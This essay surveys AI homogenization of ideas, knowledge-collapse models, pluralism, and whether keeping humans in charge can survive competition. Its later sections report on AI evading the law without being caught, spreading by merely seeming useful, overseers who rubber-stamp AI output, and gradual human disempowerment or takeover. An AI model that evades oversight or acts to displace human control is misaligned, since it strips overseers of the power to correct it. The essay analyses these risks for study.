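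These scores are hard to interpret without a good comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fell between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These typically scored about 0.7, and 20 to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% in one of the original tests. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but some comes from models repeating the same idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the time metaphors by content, 90% of the answers they obtained from the original study mentioned a river, as did 81% of the answers from 15 other models.

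Neither study shows that models' answers are less varied than people's, and people have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some human answers for comparison but discarded the responses because they suspected that most were AI-written.

Users can get more variety by asking for it. When researchers told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Companies could build such instructions into their products so users wouldn't have to think of them.

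### What happens to people's own writing

AI can help individual writers but leave readers as a whole worse off by making writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, cites an experiment in which writers who received ideas from a model wrote better stories, but the stories were more similar to each other. It also cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made the style more uniform but did not change the core content.

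*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) finds that academic writing has carried weaker traces of authors' native languages since AI writing tools arrived. This more uniform style may benefit a Korean chemist whose reviewers no longer notice her English, but the loss is more serious if her ideas also become more like everyone else's. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a comparison of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. Most such studies, however, compare purely human text with purely AI text, while many people write with a mixture of both.

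### Two models of knowledge collapse

Narrow answers from AI do lasting damage only if people stop looking elsewhere. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models the choice between AI and other sources. It treats knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people can do their own research, use AI or do nothing. Research draws an idea from anywhere on the curve. AI is cheaper but draws only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average. The latest 100 draws make up public knowledge.

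In Peterson's model, people earn more if their idea brings public knowledge closer to the true curve, so they have a reason to return to neglected subjects. Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the true curve with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two curves are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The distance was 0.09 with no discount for using AI, 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper than research, and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper.

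The result depends on how much AI leaves out. When AI covers two standard deviations on either side of the average, it does little harm. The model assumes that a new generation arrives every ten rounds and mistakes the knowledge it inherits for everything there is to know. Without this assumption, the tails still get thinner, but the loss doesn't keep growing. People can also limit the damage if they notice quickly that rare knowledge has become more valuable.

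*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which AI advice can eliminate general knowledge. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as how much risk one can bear. A woman who studies before investing her savings learns both, and some of the general knowledge she gains reaches other people. If an AI tells her exactly what to buy, she is better off, but others lose what she would have contributed. If the AI's advice is accurate enough, and people reduce their own learning enough in response, general knowledge eventually disappears.

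According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, Acemoglu and colleagues' model implies a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) calls deliberately imprecise AI politically and competitively infeasible in most cases. It also objects that the model's main result depends on how strongly people's effort responds to AI, which Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure, and that the model assumes AI can't create general knowledge. That assumption looks weaker after this autumn's mathematical proofs, although a proof that hardly anyone understands adds little to what people know. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI that generates some knowledge by itself, and find that general knowledge then shrinks but doesn't vanish.

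Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in this model has the same preferences and that its generations never overlap. In real families, a grandmother who loves a subject can teach it to a child long after it has stopped being useful to her.

These objections make a total collapse unlikely, but people who stop studying still stop adding to what others can learn. Acemoglu and colleagues find that better ways of pooling human knowledge always help, and this policy is easier to defend than making AI worse. People also need to be able to learn for themselves when the AI's answer fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which easy copying from an AI left a population no better off on average unless people could do this.

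### Beliefs that return as evidence

AI models also learn from people who have learned from AI. Suppose a critic asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then writes her own article about them. Later models may train on the article as if it were an independent opinion, and *RAG Collapse* (2026) notes that AI detectors wouldn't flag it, because a person wrote it.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop could leave a whole population permanently confident in a false belief. In their model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate the same quantity, such as the risk of a drug. Each person has some evidence of their own and consults the AI, which has already learned from everyone's beliefs. People treat its answer as independent confirmation, and so count their own evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight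 each person gives to the AI's. The group never settles on the truth if

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to lock in false beliefs. Even a service with a billion users might not do so, because the AI would probably put less weight on each user as the number of users grew. If the AI divides a total weight of 1 equally among its users, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI's judgement more than their own. Some of the Claude users in Anthropic's study behaved that way, but most conversations showed no sign of it. The people in the model also never talk to one another, and nobody discovers the double counting.

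Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people who were divided over political questions, such as whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. After the simulated people repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had access to the group's views, their opinions converged near one extreme. But one small OpenAI model played both the authority and all 100 people, so the convergence may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

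The evidence from real users is mixed. In a year of conversations between 167,000 people and ChatGPT models, the range of moral, political and religious ideas narrowed in GPT-4 users' messages but widened in GPT-3.5 users' messages. Diversity trends turned downward when new versions arrived. Among the heaviest users, all six measures agreed in direction, but only two were statistically significant. People may also use a new version for different tasks, which would change what they write about without changing what they believe.

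The later paper *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that is trained on people's beliefs and then influences them. It finds that this feedback can help people learn in many settings if the AI updates slowly enough. AIs trained on local or specialised data help in every setting modelled, and replacing them with one global AI makes people worse informed about at least one thing. This is a good argument for having many AIs, provided they differ. AIs from different companies can still be alike. Jiang and colleagues tested models from many companies, and most compared time to a river.

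### One question and three kinds of pluralism

Even a model with a wide range of ideas has to respond somehow when its users disagree about values. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways it can do this. Suppose people ask whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill adults end their lives, in a country where 60% say yes, 30% say no and 10% are unsure.

Under *Overton pluralism*, the model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of positions that the public considers acceptable. A user who asks about assisted dying would read about the right to avoid a painful death, the belief that life is sacred, and the fear that relatives might put pressure on disabled or elderly people. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and they could exclude dissenters or give weak claims the same standing as strong ones.

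Under *steerable pluralism*, the model answers from a viewpoint the user chooses. A hospital chaplain could ask for a reflection on assisted dying based on Catholic teaching, and a humanist group could ask for the case for legalizing it. Both would get useful help, but the model might reduce a tradition to a stereotype, for example by overlooking the many Catholics who disagree with their church on this issue. A developer also has to decide which viewpoints the model should refuse to adopt.

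Under *distributional pluralism*, the model's answers match those of a chosen population. If 60% of that population would answer "yes" to a question, 30% "no" and 10% "unsure", the model would give each answer about that often. A researcher could use such a model to try out a survey. But it would be a poor adviser to a dying patient, because the answer would depend on chance. The model would also repeat a cruel opinion as often as the population holds it, and someone has to choose whether that population is the patient's country or the whole world.

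Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard training makes models worse at matching a population's range of opinions. Simple remedies can still work well. In *VITAL* (2025), a set of tests on health questions, prompting an ordinary model gave better results than a more complicated system designed for pluralism. But a model can give the expected answer for the wrong reasons. In tests for *Whose Alignment?* (2026), models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's own way of deciding. A model might therefore give the chaplain an acceptable conclusion without following Catholic reasoning.

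### Living together without agreeing

A legislature still has to decide whether doctors may help patients die, however well a chatbot presents the arguments. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, think AI researchers should pay more attention to such decisions. They reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that people with enough time and information would agree on one ethics. They think societies stay together because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise let people live with disagreement.

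They propose that AI systems should take account of their setting, let communities adapt them, and keep learning from feedback. Users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over these systems. For instance, a country could legalise assisted dying but let religious hospitals refuse to provide it. The AI in a Catholic hospital would follow that hospital's rules, while the one in a public clinic would explain to patients how to apply for assisted dying.

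This arrangement works well for a patient who can choose between the two. If the Catholic hospital is the only one in town, somebody has to decide whether its religious objection outweighs the patient's legal right, and sharing authority among several bodies doesn't settle which of them should prevail. Leibo and colleagues would leave that to negotiation and law, which may be the best anyone can do. Their approach is weaker on questions of fact, because they largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion. Communities can differ over whether to permit a lethal drug, but the lethal dose doesn't depend on what they decide.

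Communities with their own AIs might also lose the common ground they need for compromise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that personalised content fragments people's shared reality. A supporter of assisted dying might see only stories of agonising deaths, while an opponent might see only stories of patients whose families wanted the inheritance. Qiu and colleagues say that personalising AI merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

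Compromise doesn't require shared values, as Leibo and colleagues can reply, but it does require some shared facts. People who lose a court case, for example, need to know what the judge decided before they can accept it. Chatbots could limit the problem by offering a range of views on public questions by default and adopting a single viewpoint only when asked, though users would still have to read the arguments they disliked.

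### Many AIs in many hands

Even if a model presents every viewpoint fairly, its owner still controls it. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) notes that when a few models distribute most knowledge, a few institutions, often private, gain the authority to decide what spreads. The usual remedy is to divide that power among more people.

In *Plurality* (2024), the economist Glen Weyl and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang argue for technology that helps people cooperate across their differences. One of their examples is Polis, an online tool that Taiwan used in 2015 when taxi drivers and supporters of Uber disagreed about regulation. Participants vote on each other's short statements. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that win support across the groups.

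Looking for agreement across groups can give different results from average approval. Suppose 70% of participants belong to a majority group and 30% to a minority group. One statement is supported by 80% of the majority and 10% of the minority, or 59% of all participants. Another is supported by 55% of each group. The first has higher average approval, but a system that looks for agreement across groups would choose the second because more than half of each group supports it. Such a system lets people with different values act together without making the minority adopt the majority's view, but it can't help when the groups agree on nothing important.

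Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more concerned with protecting groups from attack. In the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines and secure software. Mountains helped Switzerland stay independent for centuries by making it hard to invade. If technology gave everyone similar protection, small communities could keep their own ways of life without a powerful protector.

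Buterin doubted that a balance among many superintelligent AIs would last, because he had seen how hard it was for Ethereum to stop any one program from dominating its network. Defensive technology also helps only while defence stays ahead of attack, and an AI that finds software flaws for its owner to repair can also find them for an attacker.

### A single guarantor

People could create one authority to protect diversity instead of relying on a balance of power. It might be a world government or an AI like the night watchman, one of Alexander's five versions of handover. Each community would live as it chose, and the authority would stop any of them from conquering the others.

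If power stays divided among many independent groups, competition between them may erode diversity, because groups that give up customs that slow their growth can outgrow those that keep them. A single authority that guaranteed diversity could prevent this, but creating it would end that division of power, because nobody else could overrule it.

Supporters of a world with many powers can answer that rivalry also protects diversity. Jews who fled the Portuguese Inquisition could settle in Amsterdam because the Inquisition had no authority there. Under one world ruler, they would have had nowhere to go. Leibo and colleagues add that overlapping institutions can monitor and punish any group that tries to dominate the rest. But Europe's rival states also conquered much of the world and suppressed many of its languages and religions.

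Supporters of a guarantor can answer that most people care more about living in their own way than about how many sovereign powers exist. The Ottoman Empire let many communities live in their own way for centuries. A guarantor with no rivals would have no military reason to make its subjects alike. Independent courts could also limit its powers, as could a requirement that several different AIs all approve its actions.

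The Ottoman example also shows that a guarantor can turn on the communities it protects. In 1915 the empire's government deported its Armenian subjects and killed perhaps a million of them. It was fighting a world war, so a guarantor without enemies might behave better, but none has ever existed. Even a well-meaning guarantor would have to decide what counts as coercion. If a community refuses to send girls to school, the guarantor can overrule the community's values or abandon the girls who want to leave. Either choice favours some people's values over others', and only the guarantor could reverse it.

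It is safer to start with many powers and give common institutions only narrow tasks, such as preventing attacks. If this failed to protect diversity, people could still strengthen those institutions. If they instead created an all-powerful guarantor of diversity and regretted it, they would need its permission to undo it. But the powers have to stay closely enough matched to restrain one another. A country or company that gained a decisive lead in AI could impose itself as the guarantor without others' consent.

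## Whether preservation can withstand competition

Closely matched powers can restrain one another, but each also has to keep up with the rest. If a firm, state or group can gain strength by replacing people with better machines, those that don't will fall behind. This pressure could defeat an arrangement for preserving human relevance, pluralism or expertise even if nearly everyone wanted it.

### Four premises

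The argument that preservation is unstable has four premises.

1. Keeping people in a role costs something once machines would do it better.
2. Rivals can avoid that cost by using the machines.
3. Those who avoid it grow faster, or win more contests.
4. Nobody can enforce restraint on everyone.

If all four hold, a society that keeps people in such roles will have a shrinking share of the world's wealth and power. Eventually it will have to give up those roles or accept having little influence.

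In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the "Phase 2" problem. In Phase 1, people have to align AI with its users and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, in Phase 2 they have to find a stable way to keep control of the future while AI is far more capable than they are. Mowshowitz expects them to lose control by default, even if every AI obeys its owner. A company whose AI waits for approval loses to one whose AI doesn't, so owners give up one decision after another. He therefore calls the alternatives to a handover "severely unstable" in his December 2026 essay.

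The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that American and Chinese AIs would ever collude against people, and expected "checks and balances forever". Mowshowitz replied that they don't need to collude, because competition between AIs pushes their owners to give them more freedom, and people would have to act together to stop this.

### Selection among states

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, now at DeepMind, gave the argument a general form in 2015 under the name "military-economic adaptationism". As Genewein and colleagues summarise it, those who adopt technologies that make them richer or stronger tend to survive and expand, while those who resist tend to lose influence or disappear. The theory leaves room for small-scale choices, such as a town banning cars from its centre, but over a century the countries that shape the world will mostly be those that built engines.

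Competition can push states to automate even when their leaders don't want to dominate anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that states have no world authority to protect them, so they maintain their own strength for security. If automated labour becomes a main source of economic strength, a government that rejects it also takes a military risk.

Competitors in a high-stakes contest have a reason to sacrifice anything valuable that gets in the way of performance. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, calls the resulting loss "value erosion". One of his examples comes from Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a hearing in Congress, where he planned to answer any proposal to break up Facebook by saying that it would strengthen Chinese companies. The example also shows why such arguments deserve suspicion, since a company can exaggerate foreign competition to avoid rules it dislikes.

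There is some historical evidence that rivalry speeds up the adoption of technology. *Technological Change and the International System* examines how countries took up twenty technologies between 1820 and 2009, using more than 90,000 observations. Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states, and changes in the spread of power came before changes in adoption. The study doesn't show that slow adopters disappear, but it poses a difficulty for pluralists, because having many independent powers seems to put each under more pressure to automate.

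The essay *No True Scotland* collects cases of premodern societies that took different technological paths, and argues that societies have had more workable options than people assume. How much these cases support the prospect of preservation depends on how exposed the societies were to rivals. For two centuries from the 1630s, Japan's rulers shut out most foreign contact and restricted gunmaking. Then American warships forced the country to open its ports in the 1850s, and within a few decades Japan had built a modern army.

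Another objection is that technology and competition have mostly been good for people so far. Dafoe answers that the adoption of farming didn't obviously improve most lives. He thinks the gains since the Industrial Revolution may have depended on employers and states needing people, a dependence that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to end. If he is right, the past two centuries are a poor guide to an economy that no longer needs people.

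### Selection among AIs

Competition also affects which AI systems spread. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, notes that natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Web browsers meet these conditions, though they aren't alive. Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft's replacement uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, a rival browser.

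AI agents also meet the conditions for natural selection. A business agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will sometimes make its owner more money, and other firms will copy it. If it starts as 1% of all agents and its ratio to the stricter kind grows by 10% each generation, it would make up 54% of agents after 50 generations and over 99% after 100. New versions of software can appear within days, and Hendrycks expects AIs that design other AIs to shorten the interval much further.

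Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be "selfish", by which he means that they spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build AIs that are more intelligent but less well understood. This use of the word is so broad that it would cover translation software that puts a translator out of work, even if everyone else was glad to have the software. Part of the conclusion is therefore that useful machines replace workers, which is less alarming than the rest.

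People also do much of the selecting. Today's dogs descend from the tamer wolves because people fed and bred those instead of the ones that bit. Similarly, a government that heavily fined companies for what their agents did could make the lawless agent spread more slowly than the strict one. This works only while people can tell the two apart, and Hendrycks points out that an AI can spread by merely appearing useful. He also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection.

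Hendrycks thinks AIs might at first keep people around for variety, since a mixed group often makes better decisions than a uniform one. But adding much less capable members doesn't improve a group's decisions, just as adding toddlers wouldn't improve a jury of adults, and teams of different AIs could provide all the variety they needed.

### What a slower growth rate costs

The strength of the third premise depends on how large the disadvantage is and whether it accumulates. Suppose two economies start with equal output. One keeps people in many roles and grows by 5% a year, while the other automates those roles and grows by 8%. After 50 years, the slower economy produces about 20% of their combined output.

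The slower economy is more than eleven times as rich as when it started. Its citizens may be content, and if nobody threatens them, they have little reason to regret choosing slower growth. But they have lost influence. The faster economy now produces four times as much, so with a quarter of its output it could spend as much on weapons as the slower economy produces in total.

The loss is much smaller if preserving human roles lowers an economy's output but not its growth rate. Suppose both economies grow by 8% a year, but the one that keeps people in their roles always produces a tenth less than it otherwise would. Its share of their combined output falls from 50% to 47% and stays there. Whether growth slows depends on which roles are preserved. Insisting on human judges and nursery teachers lowers a country's output by a steady proportion, but insisting on human researchers and investors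 slows the activities that produce growth, so the country falls further behind each year.

Firms can tolerate less inefficiency than countries can. A country that is 10% less productive than its neighbours still trades with them, and its people live slightly less well, but a firm with costs 10% above its competitors' may lose all its customers. This is a reason to impose a rule on a whole industry rather than rely on the goodwill of individual employers.

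### What a human step costs in time

Keeping people in a process also slows it down. In a second illustration, a defence ministry needs 100 days to design and approve a new drone. Machines now do 95 days' worth of that work, but officials must still spend the other 5 days checking the design and deciding whether to build it. If the machines work 100 times as fast as people, the whole process takes 5.95 days, which is only about 17 times as fast as before.

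| Speed of machines | Time with the human step | Time for a fully automated rival | Rival's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human speed | 14.5 days | 10 days | 1.5 times faster |
| 100 times | 5.95 days | 1 day | 6 times faster |
| 1,000 times | 5.1 days | 0.1 days | 51 times faster |

The officials do the same work in every row, but the ministry gives up more speed by keeping them as everything around them gets faster. However fast the machines get, the ministry cannot become more than 20 times faster than it was unless it cuts the human step.

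It could work on many drones at once, so that slow approval of each didn't limit the total. But approving a hundred times as many designs would take officials a hundred times as many hours, and there are only so many competent officials. Alternatively, officials could set limits in advance and review the results afterwards, as a company's shareholders do. This adds almost no delay and may be the best way to keep people in charge of fast processes, but officials would lose the chance to stop a mistake before it happened.

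Some military decisions can't wait even a few seconds for a human. Dafoe writes that the American Department of Defense long prioritized keeping a human in the loop, though supporters of the policy conceded that this was impossible when a response had to be instant. A cyber-attack that spreads in milliseconds is over before anyone has read the alert. The pressure to decide quickly is weaker elsewhere. A legislature that takes six months to decide how to tax land will rarely lose anything to a foreign legislature that decides in a minute.

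Organisations may stop having humans check an AI's work even without pressure from a close rival. In a scenario by Hendrycks, overseers check the work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, managers remove the check to save money. Mowshowitz adds that the overseers will know they are the slowest part of the process. They can expect to lose their jobs if they argue with the AI too often, so they have a reason to approve whatever it proposes.

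### Comfort gets cheaper

Support for people may be easier to sustain under competition. As a third illustration, suppose that supporting everyone who has no other income costs 10% of output, and that this cost grows by 2% a year while output grows by 8%. After 50 years, people receive 2.7 times as much as at the start, but the cost has fallen to about 0.6% of output. A state or company that refused to pay it would gain almost no advantage over its rivals.

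Competition therefore has opposite effects on people's comfort and their role in decisions, though the two are often discussed together. As machines improve, keeping people comfortable takes a smaller share of a society's resources, while keeping them involved in decisions puts it at a greater competitive disadvantage. A society under heavy competitive pressure could stop consulting its citizens early on and still treat them generously for centuries.

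Support would cost more than this if machines bid up the price of land and energy, and someone must also want to pay for it. Mowshowitz argues that monkeys survive in a world run by people because many people want them to and can afford it, and that checks and balances between people do not protect monkeys. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes a fairly smooth transition, no global control over AI and a superintelligence that may well be somewhat nice, and still guesses that most biological humans would die out 10 to 80 years later. The low cost of support counts against this guess, but even affordable support would last only as long as someone remained willing to provide it.

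### Copying the rival's strategy

Perhaps people don't have to lose any influence, because they can copy whatever a rival does to get ahead. In games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make a spare move and then use the second player's strategy. Mathematicians call this a strategy-stealing argument.

Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), applies the idea to AI. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor had argued that if people divide into 99 groups, and each can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI. Together they would keep 99%. For this to work, people would need aligned AI as capable as the unaligned AI.

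People's living expenses would not ruin them. Suppose the unaligned AI reinvests everything it earns and grows by 8% a year, while people spend a tenth of what they earn and grow by 7.2%. After 50 years, people would still have 98.6% of the total. A group that starts with nearly everything can grow slightly more slowly for a very long time and still hold most of the total, which a comparison of two equal economies would not show.

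The assumption can also fail in other ways. AI may be better at pursuing some goals than others. Success at making money is easier to measure than success at keeping a town a good place to grow up, so AIs with the first kind of goal could gain an advantage over AIs with the second, even if both were perfectly obedient. An aligned AI that keeps asking its owner what to do would also act more slowly than one that pursued a fixed goal of its own.

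Copying a rival's strategy does not always help. If a rival plans to destroy everyone else in a surprise attack, people could copy it only by discovering the plan and striking first, which few would want to do. A rival made up of machines could release a deadly virus without harming itself, but people who released the same virus in response would mostly kill other people.

The strategy-stealing assumption also doesn't secure what many supporters of preservation want, which is for people to remain needed. If the rival's winning strategy is to remove people from research, management and military command, copying it means removing them too. The owners keep their share of the world's resources and, if their AI stays loyal, high-level control over how those resources are used. But researchers, managers and officers lose their roles, and people training for those roles lose the chance to fill them.

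Mowshowitz doubts even the part about ownership. He expects many people to set up AIs as independent agents, because an AI free to act achieves more than one under human control. Once enough people had done this, humans would own resources in name only, or not at all. But his argument is strongest for owners who are already under pressure. The 99 groups in Christiano's example start with such a large advantage that they could refuse to free their AIs and still keep most of what they had, as long as they didn't compete just as fiercely among themselves.

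### Protections that have lasted

Labour law shows that costly protections for people can survive competition. In 1847 Britain limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours' work a day. Mill owners warned that foreign competitors would ruin them, but British cotton went on to dominate world trade for decades. Rich countries have since added safety rules, paid holidays and limits on dismissal, and have kept most of them through a century of trade with countries that have fewer protections.

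American child labour law shows how a protection can withstand competition. States that wanted to keep children out of factories feared losing business to states that allowed child labour. In 1938 Congress barred factories that employed children from shipping their goods across state lines. A mill in Massachusetts could then obey the rule without losing orders to a mill in Georgia that employed children, and inspectors could check compliance by visiting factories.

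Labour laws also had advantages that rules favouring human workers over machines may lack. Rested workers make fewer mistakes, and children who go to school become more productive adults, so the laws cost employers less than they feared. The people these laws protected could also vote and strike. A rule that kept human managers in companies that machines could run better would cost more each year, and the people it protected would have less and less power to defend it.

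Some protections survive because the businesses they cover face little competition from outside the jurisdiction. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, although machines have long let them do it safely. The law adds a little to the cost of each sale, but it applies to every filling station in the state, and drivers won't travel far to fill up. This suggests that human roles in local services, such as teaching, nursing and policing, will be easier to preserve than roles in industries that sell worldwide.

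The Amish, Christian communities found mostly in the United States, are a more ambitious case. They decide together which technologies to accept, and generally refuse cars and mains electricity. Their population has grown from a few thousand in 1900 to around 400,000, and doubles about every 20 years because they have large families and most of their children stay. They are growing faster than the society around them, which adopted the technologies they refused, so rejecting a powerful technology doesn't always make a group shrink.

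The Amish can preserve their way of life because others provide what they don't provide for themselves. The American army defends their land, though they refuse to fight, and American courts enforce their claim to it. Congress exempted them from Social Security taxes in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let them take their children out of school after eighth grade. They sell furniture and food to rich neighbours. They make up little more than one in a thousand Americans, so tolerating them places little burden on the rest of the country.

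Competition still affects the Amish. As farmland has become more expensive, many Amish men have gone to work in construction or small workshops. The Amish also have almost no influence over the country that protects them. People who lived this way within a machine economy could keep their skills, customs and usefulness to one another, which are much of what preservation is meant to protect. But they would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines, as the Amish depend on that of Congress.

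### What a lead can buy

A leader can be inefficient for a while without being overtaken. If an economy is twice as large as its rival and grows by 5% a year while the rival grows by 8%, the rival needs about 25 years to catch up. If it is ten times as large, the rival needs about 82 years. Mowshowitz observes that existing societies often serve people terribly and survive anyway, because at present levels of technology they have so much surplus to waste. He expects much fiercer competition among AIs to use up that surplus.

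The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed a way to keep people in control. As Mowshowitz describes it, people would monitor their AIs closely and make sure that aligned AIs stayed ahead of misaligned ones. The aligned AIs would use their lead to keep the others too weak to endanger the world. Barak says this won't happen on the present course, and that people will quickly lose control. His plan would need a cap on the rate of AI progress so that people could keep up with the AIs they monitor, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

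The leading companies may also be the least likely to use their advantage to benefit people. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, claims that betting on AI has been the best predictor of organisations' success in recent decades, and that organisations end up devoting more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal. If this is right, the leading company will usually be the one that sacrificed least for other goals. To use its lead to benefit people, it would have to change its habits just after they had put it ahead.

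When nobody has a clear lead, rivals may accept extraordinary risks. Dafoe uses a simple model of a contest in which each of two sides keeps raising the risk of disaster until one gives way. In this model, rational players each accept, on average, a loss equal to a third of the prize's value. If a leader thinks winning would improve on the present as much as nuclear war would worsen it, the model implies that the leader should be willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Dafoe finds it mildly encouraging that rational players stop before disaster is certain, but warns that real leaders may be overconfident, care about honour or underestimate risks that nobody has experienced. A government willing to accept such a risk would be unlikely to hesitate to replace its human analysts with AI.

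A lead is therefore most valuable if its holder uses the time to change the conditions of competition. One way to do this, which Mowshowitz suggests as a fallback, is to solve alignment first and then ask an aligned AI that is smarter than humans how to keep humans in control. He worries that by then someone may have taken an irreversible step, such as giving everyone their own superintelligence.

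### When preservation would be stable

An arrangement can survive competition if it puts those who keep it at very little disadvantage, if it binds everyone who matters and others can check that they comply, or if those who keep it can defend themselves against stronger rivals.

*Low cost* is the simplest condition. If preserving human roles reduced growth from 8% to 7.9% a year, an economy that started the same size as a rival growing at 8% would still have 49% of their combined output after 50 years. Support for people who don't work, much training in skills that society might need in an emergency, and human control of slow decisions about laws, rights and public spending probably all meet this condition. A human veto over each action of a trading firm or an air defence system doesn't, and the disadvantage grows as machines get faster.

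*Universal coverage* removes the advantage of refusing to take part. It has to include every competitor that could gain a decisive advantage, but not every small community. A legislature can achieve this within one country, but it is much harder between countries. Genewein and colleagues call harmonised international standards an "elusive, perhaps unrealistic" target, and add that if only some countries adopt safety rules, AI development may move to the others. Mowshowitz argues that limits on using AI would be harder to agree on than limits on building it, because almost every firm, government and individual could gain by breaking them.

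Coverage means little without *verifiable compliance*. A competitor who would gain g by secretly breaking a rule, and who faces a penalty P with a probability d of getting caught, has a reason to comply only if

d · P > g.

If cheating brings in $1 billion and inspectors catch one cheat in five, the penalty has to exceed $5 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. As machines improve, the gain from secretly using them rises, so penalties or inspections have to become stricter for the rule to remain as effective.

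AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Drawing on work with Zaidi, Dafoe gives several reasons: dangerous uses are hard to separate from beneficial ones, the technology is far more valuable outside the military, and it has spread much more widely. Nuclear tests and missile deployments are also easier to observe than a cyber-weapon. An inspector who sees enough to reassure one side may learn enough to help it attack the other, so states with the most to hide will resist inspection.

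Rules that keep people in a decision can also fail because a person can sign whatever a machine has decided. Mowshowitz expects many people to agree to act as "sock puppets" for AIs. An inspector can count chips in a data centre, watch a pilot take a simulator test or confirm that a human judge is sitting in court, but can't easily tell whether the judge thought about the case. Rules that depend on visible facts are therefore more likely to hold than rules that require meaningful human involvement.

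A *decisive advantage for defenders* would make relative size matter less. Nuclear weapons nearly provide one for the states that have them. Dafoe notes that once a country can reliably retaliate, its 300th warhead adds little, and China kept fewer than 300 for nearly six decades while its rivals had thousands. A poorer state with such a deterrent can organise its economy inefficiently without inviting an invasion. Buterin hopes that gentler technologies, such as vaccines and secure software, can give defenders a similar advantage.

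AI might weaken these defences. Dafoe fears that further improvements in AI, unlike those in nuclear weapons, may each keep bringing a large military benefit. In the forum discussion *Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI*, one commenter doubts that a world of a hundred AI powers could last more than a few years, because blowing things up is easier than building things that can't be blown up.

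A fixed defensive advantage would also run out eventually. If an attacker needed three times the defender's resources, the economy growing at 5% would be safe from the one growing at 8% for about 39 years. After that, it would need better defences or faster growth. Strong defences could also undermine the other route to stability, agreements between states. A state that nobody can coerce can keep its own people in charge, but it can also break any agreement that would have let other states do the same.

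## Proposals for keeping people in charge

Proposals for keeping people in charge include reserving certain decisions for people, giving everyone an AI that represents them, limiting how capable AI becomes, and trying to make people more capable. They differ in how much cooperation they need. A country can keep its judges human on its own, but capping AI's abilities achieves little if a rival keeps building more capable systems.

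### Decisions that only a person may make

A reserved role is a position or decision that law or custom keeps for humans, however capable machines become. To create one, a legislature picks the decision, says who must make it, and lets people challenge any decision a machine makes instead. California did this for health insurance. Since January 2025, insurers there may use AI to review treatment requests, but only a physician or another qualified clinician may refuse one as medically unnecessary.

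Governments have adopted similar rules elsewhere, and most of them leave something important open.

| Rule | What it reserves for people | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, 2018 | With some exceptions, people can refuse important decisions that a machine alone makes about them | How much a person must do before the decision is no longer the machine's alone |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Overseers must be able to override "high-risk" systems, and two people must usually confirm a remote face-recognition match before anyone acts on it | Whether overseers will disagree with the machine in practice |
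| California's insurance law, 2025 | A clinician must make any refusal on medical grounds | How long the clinician must spend on it |
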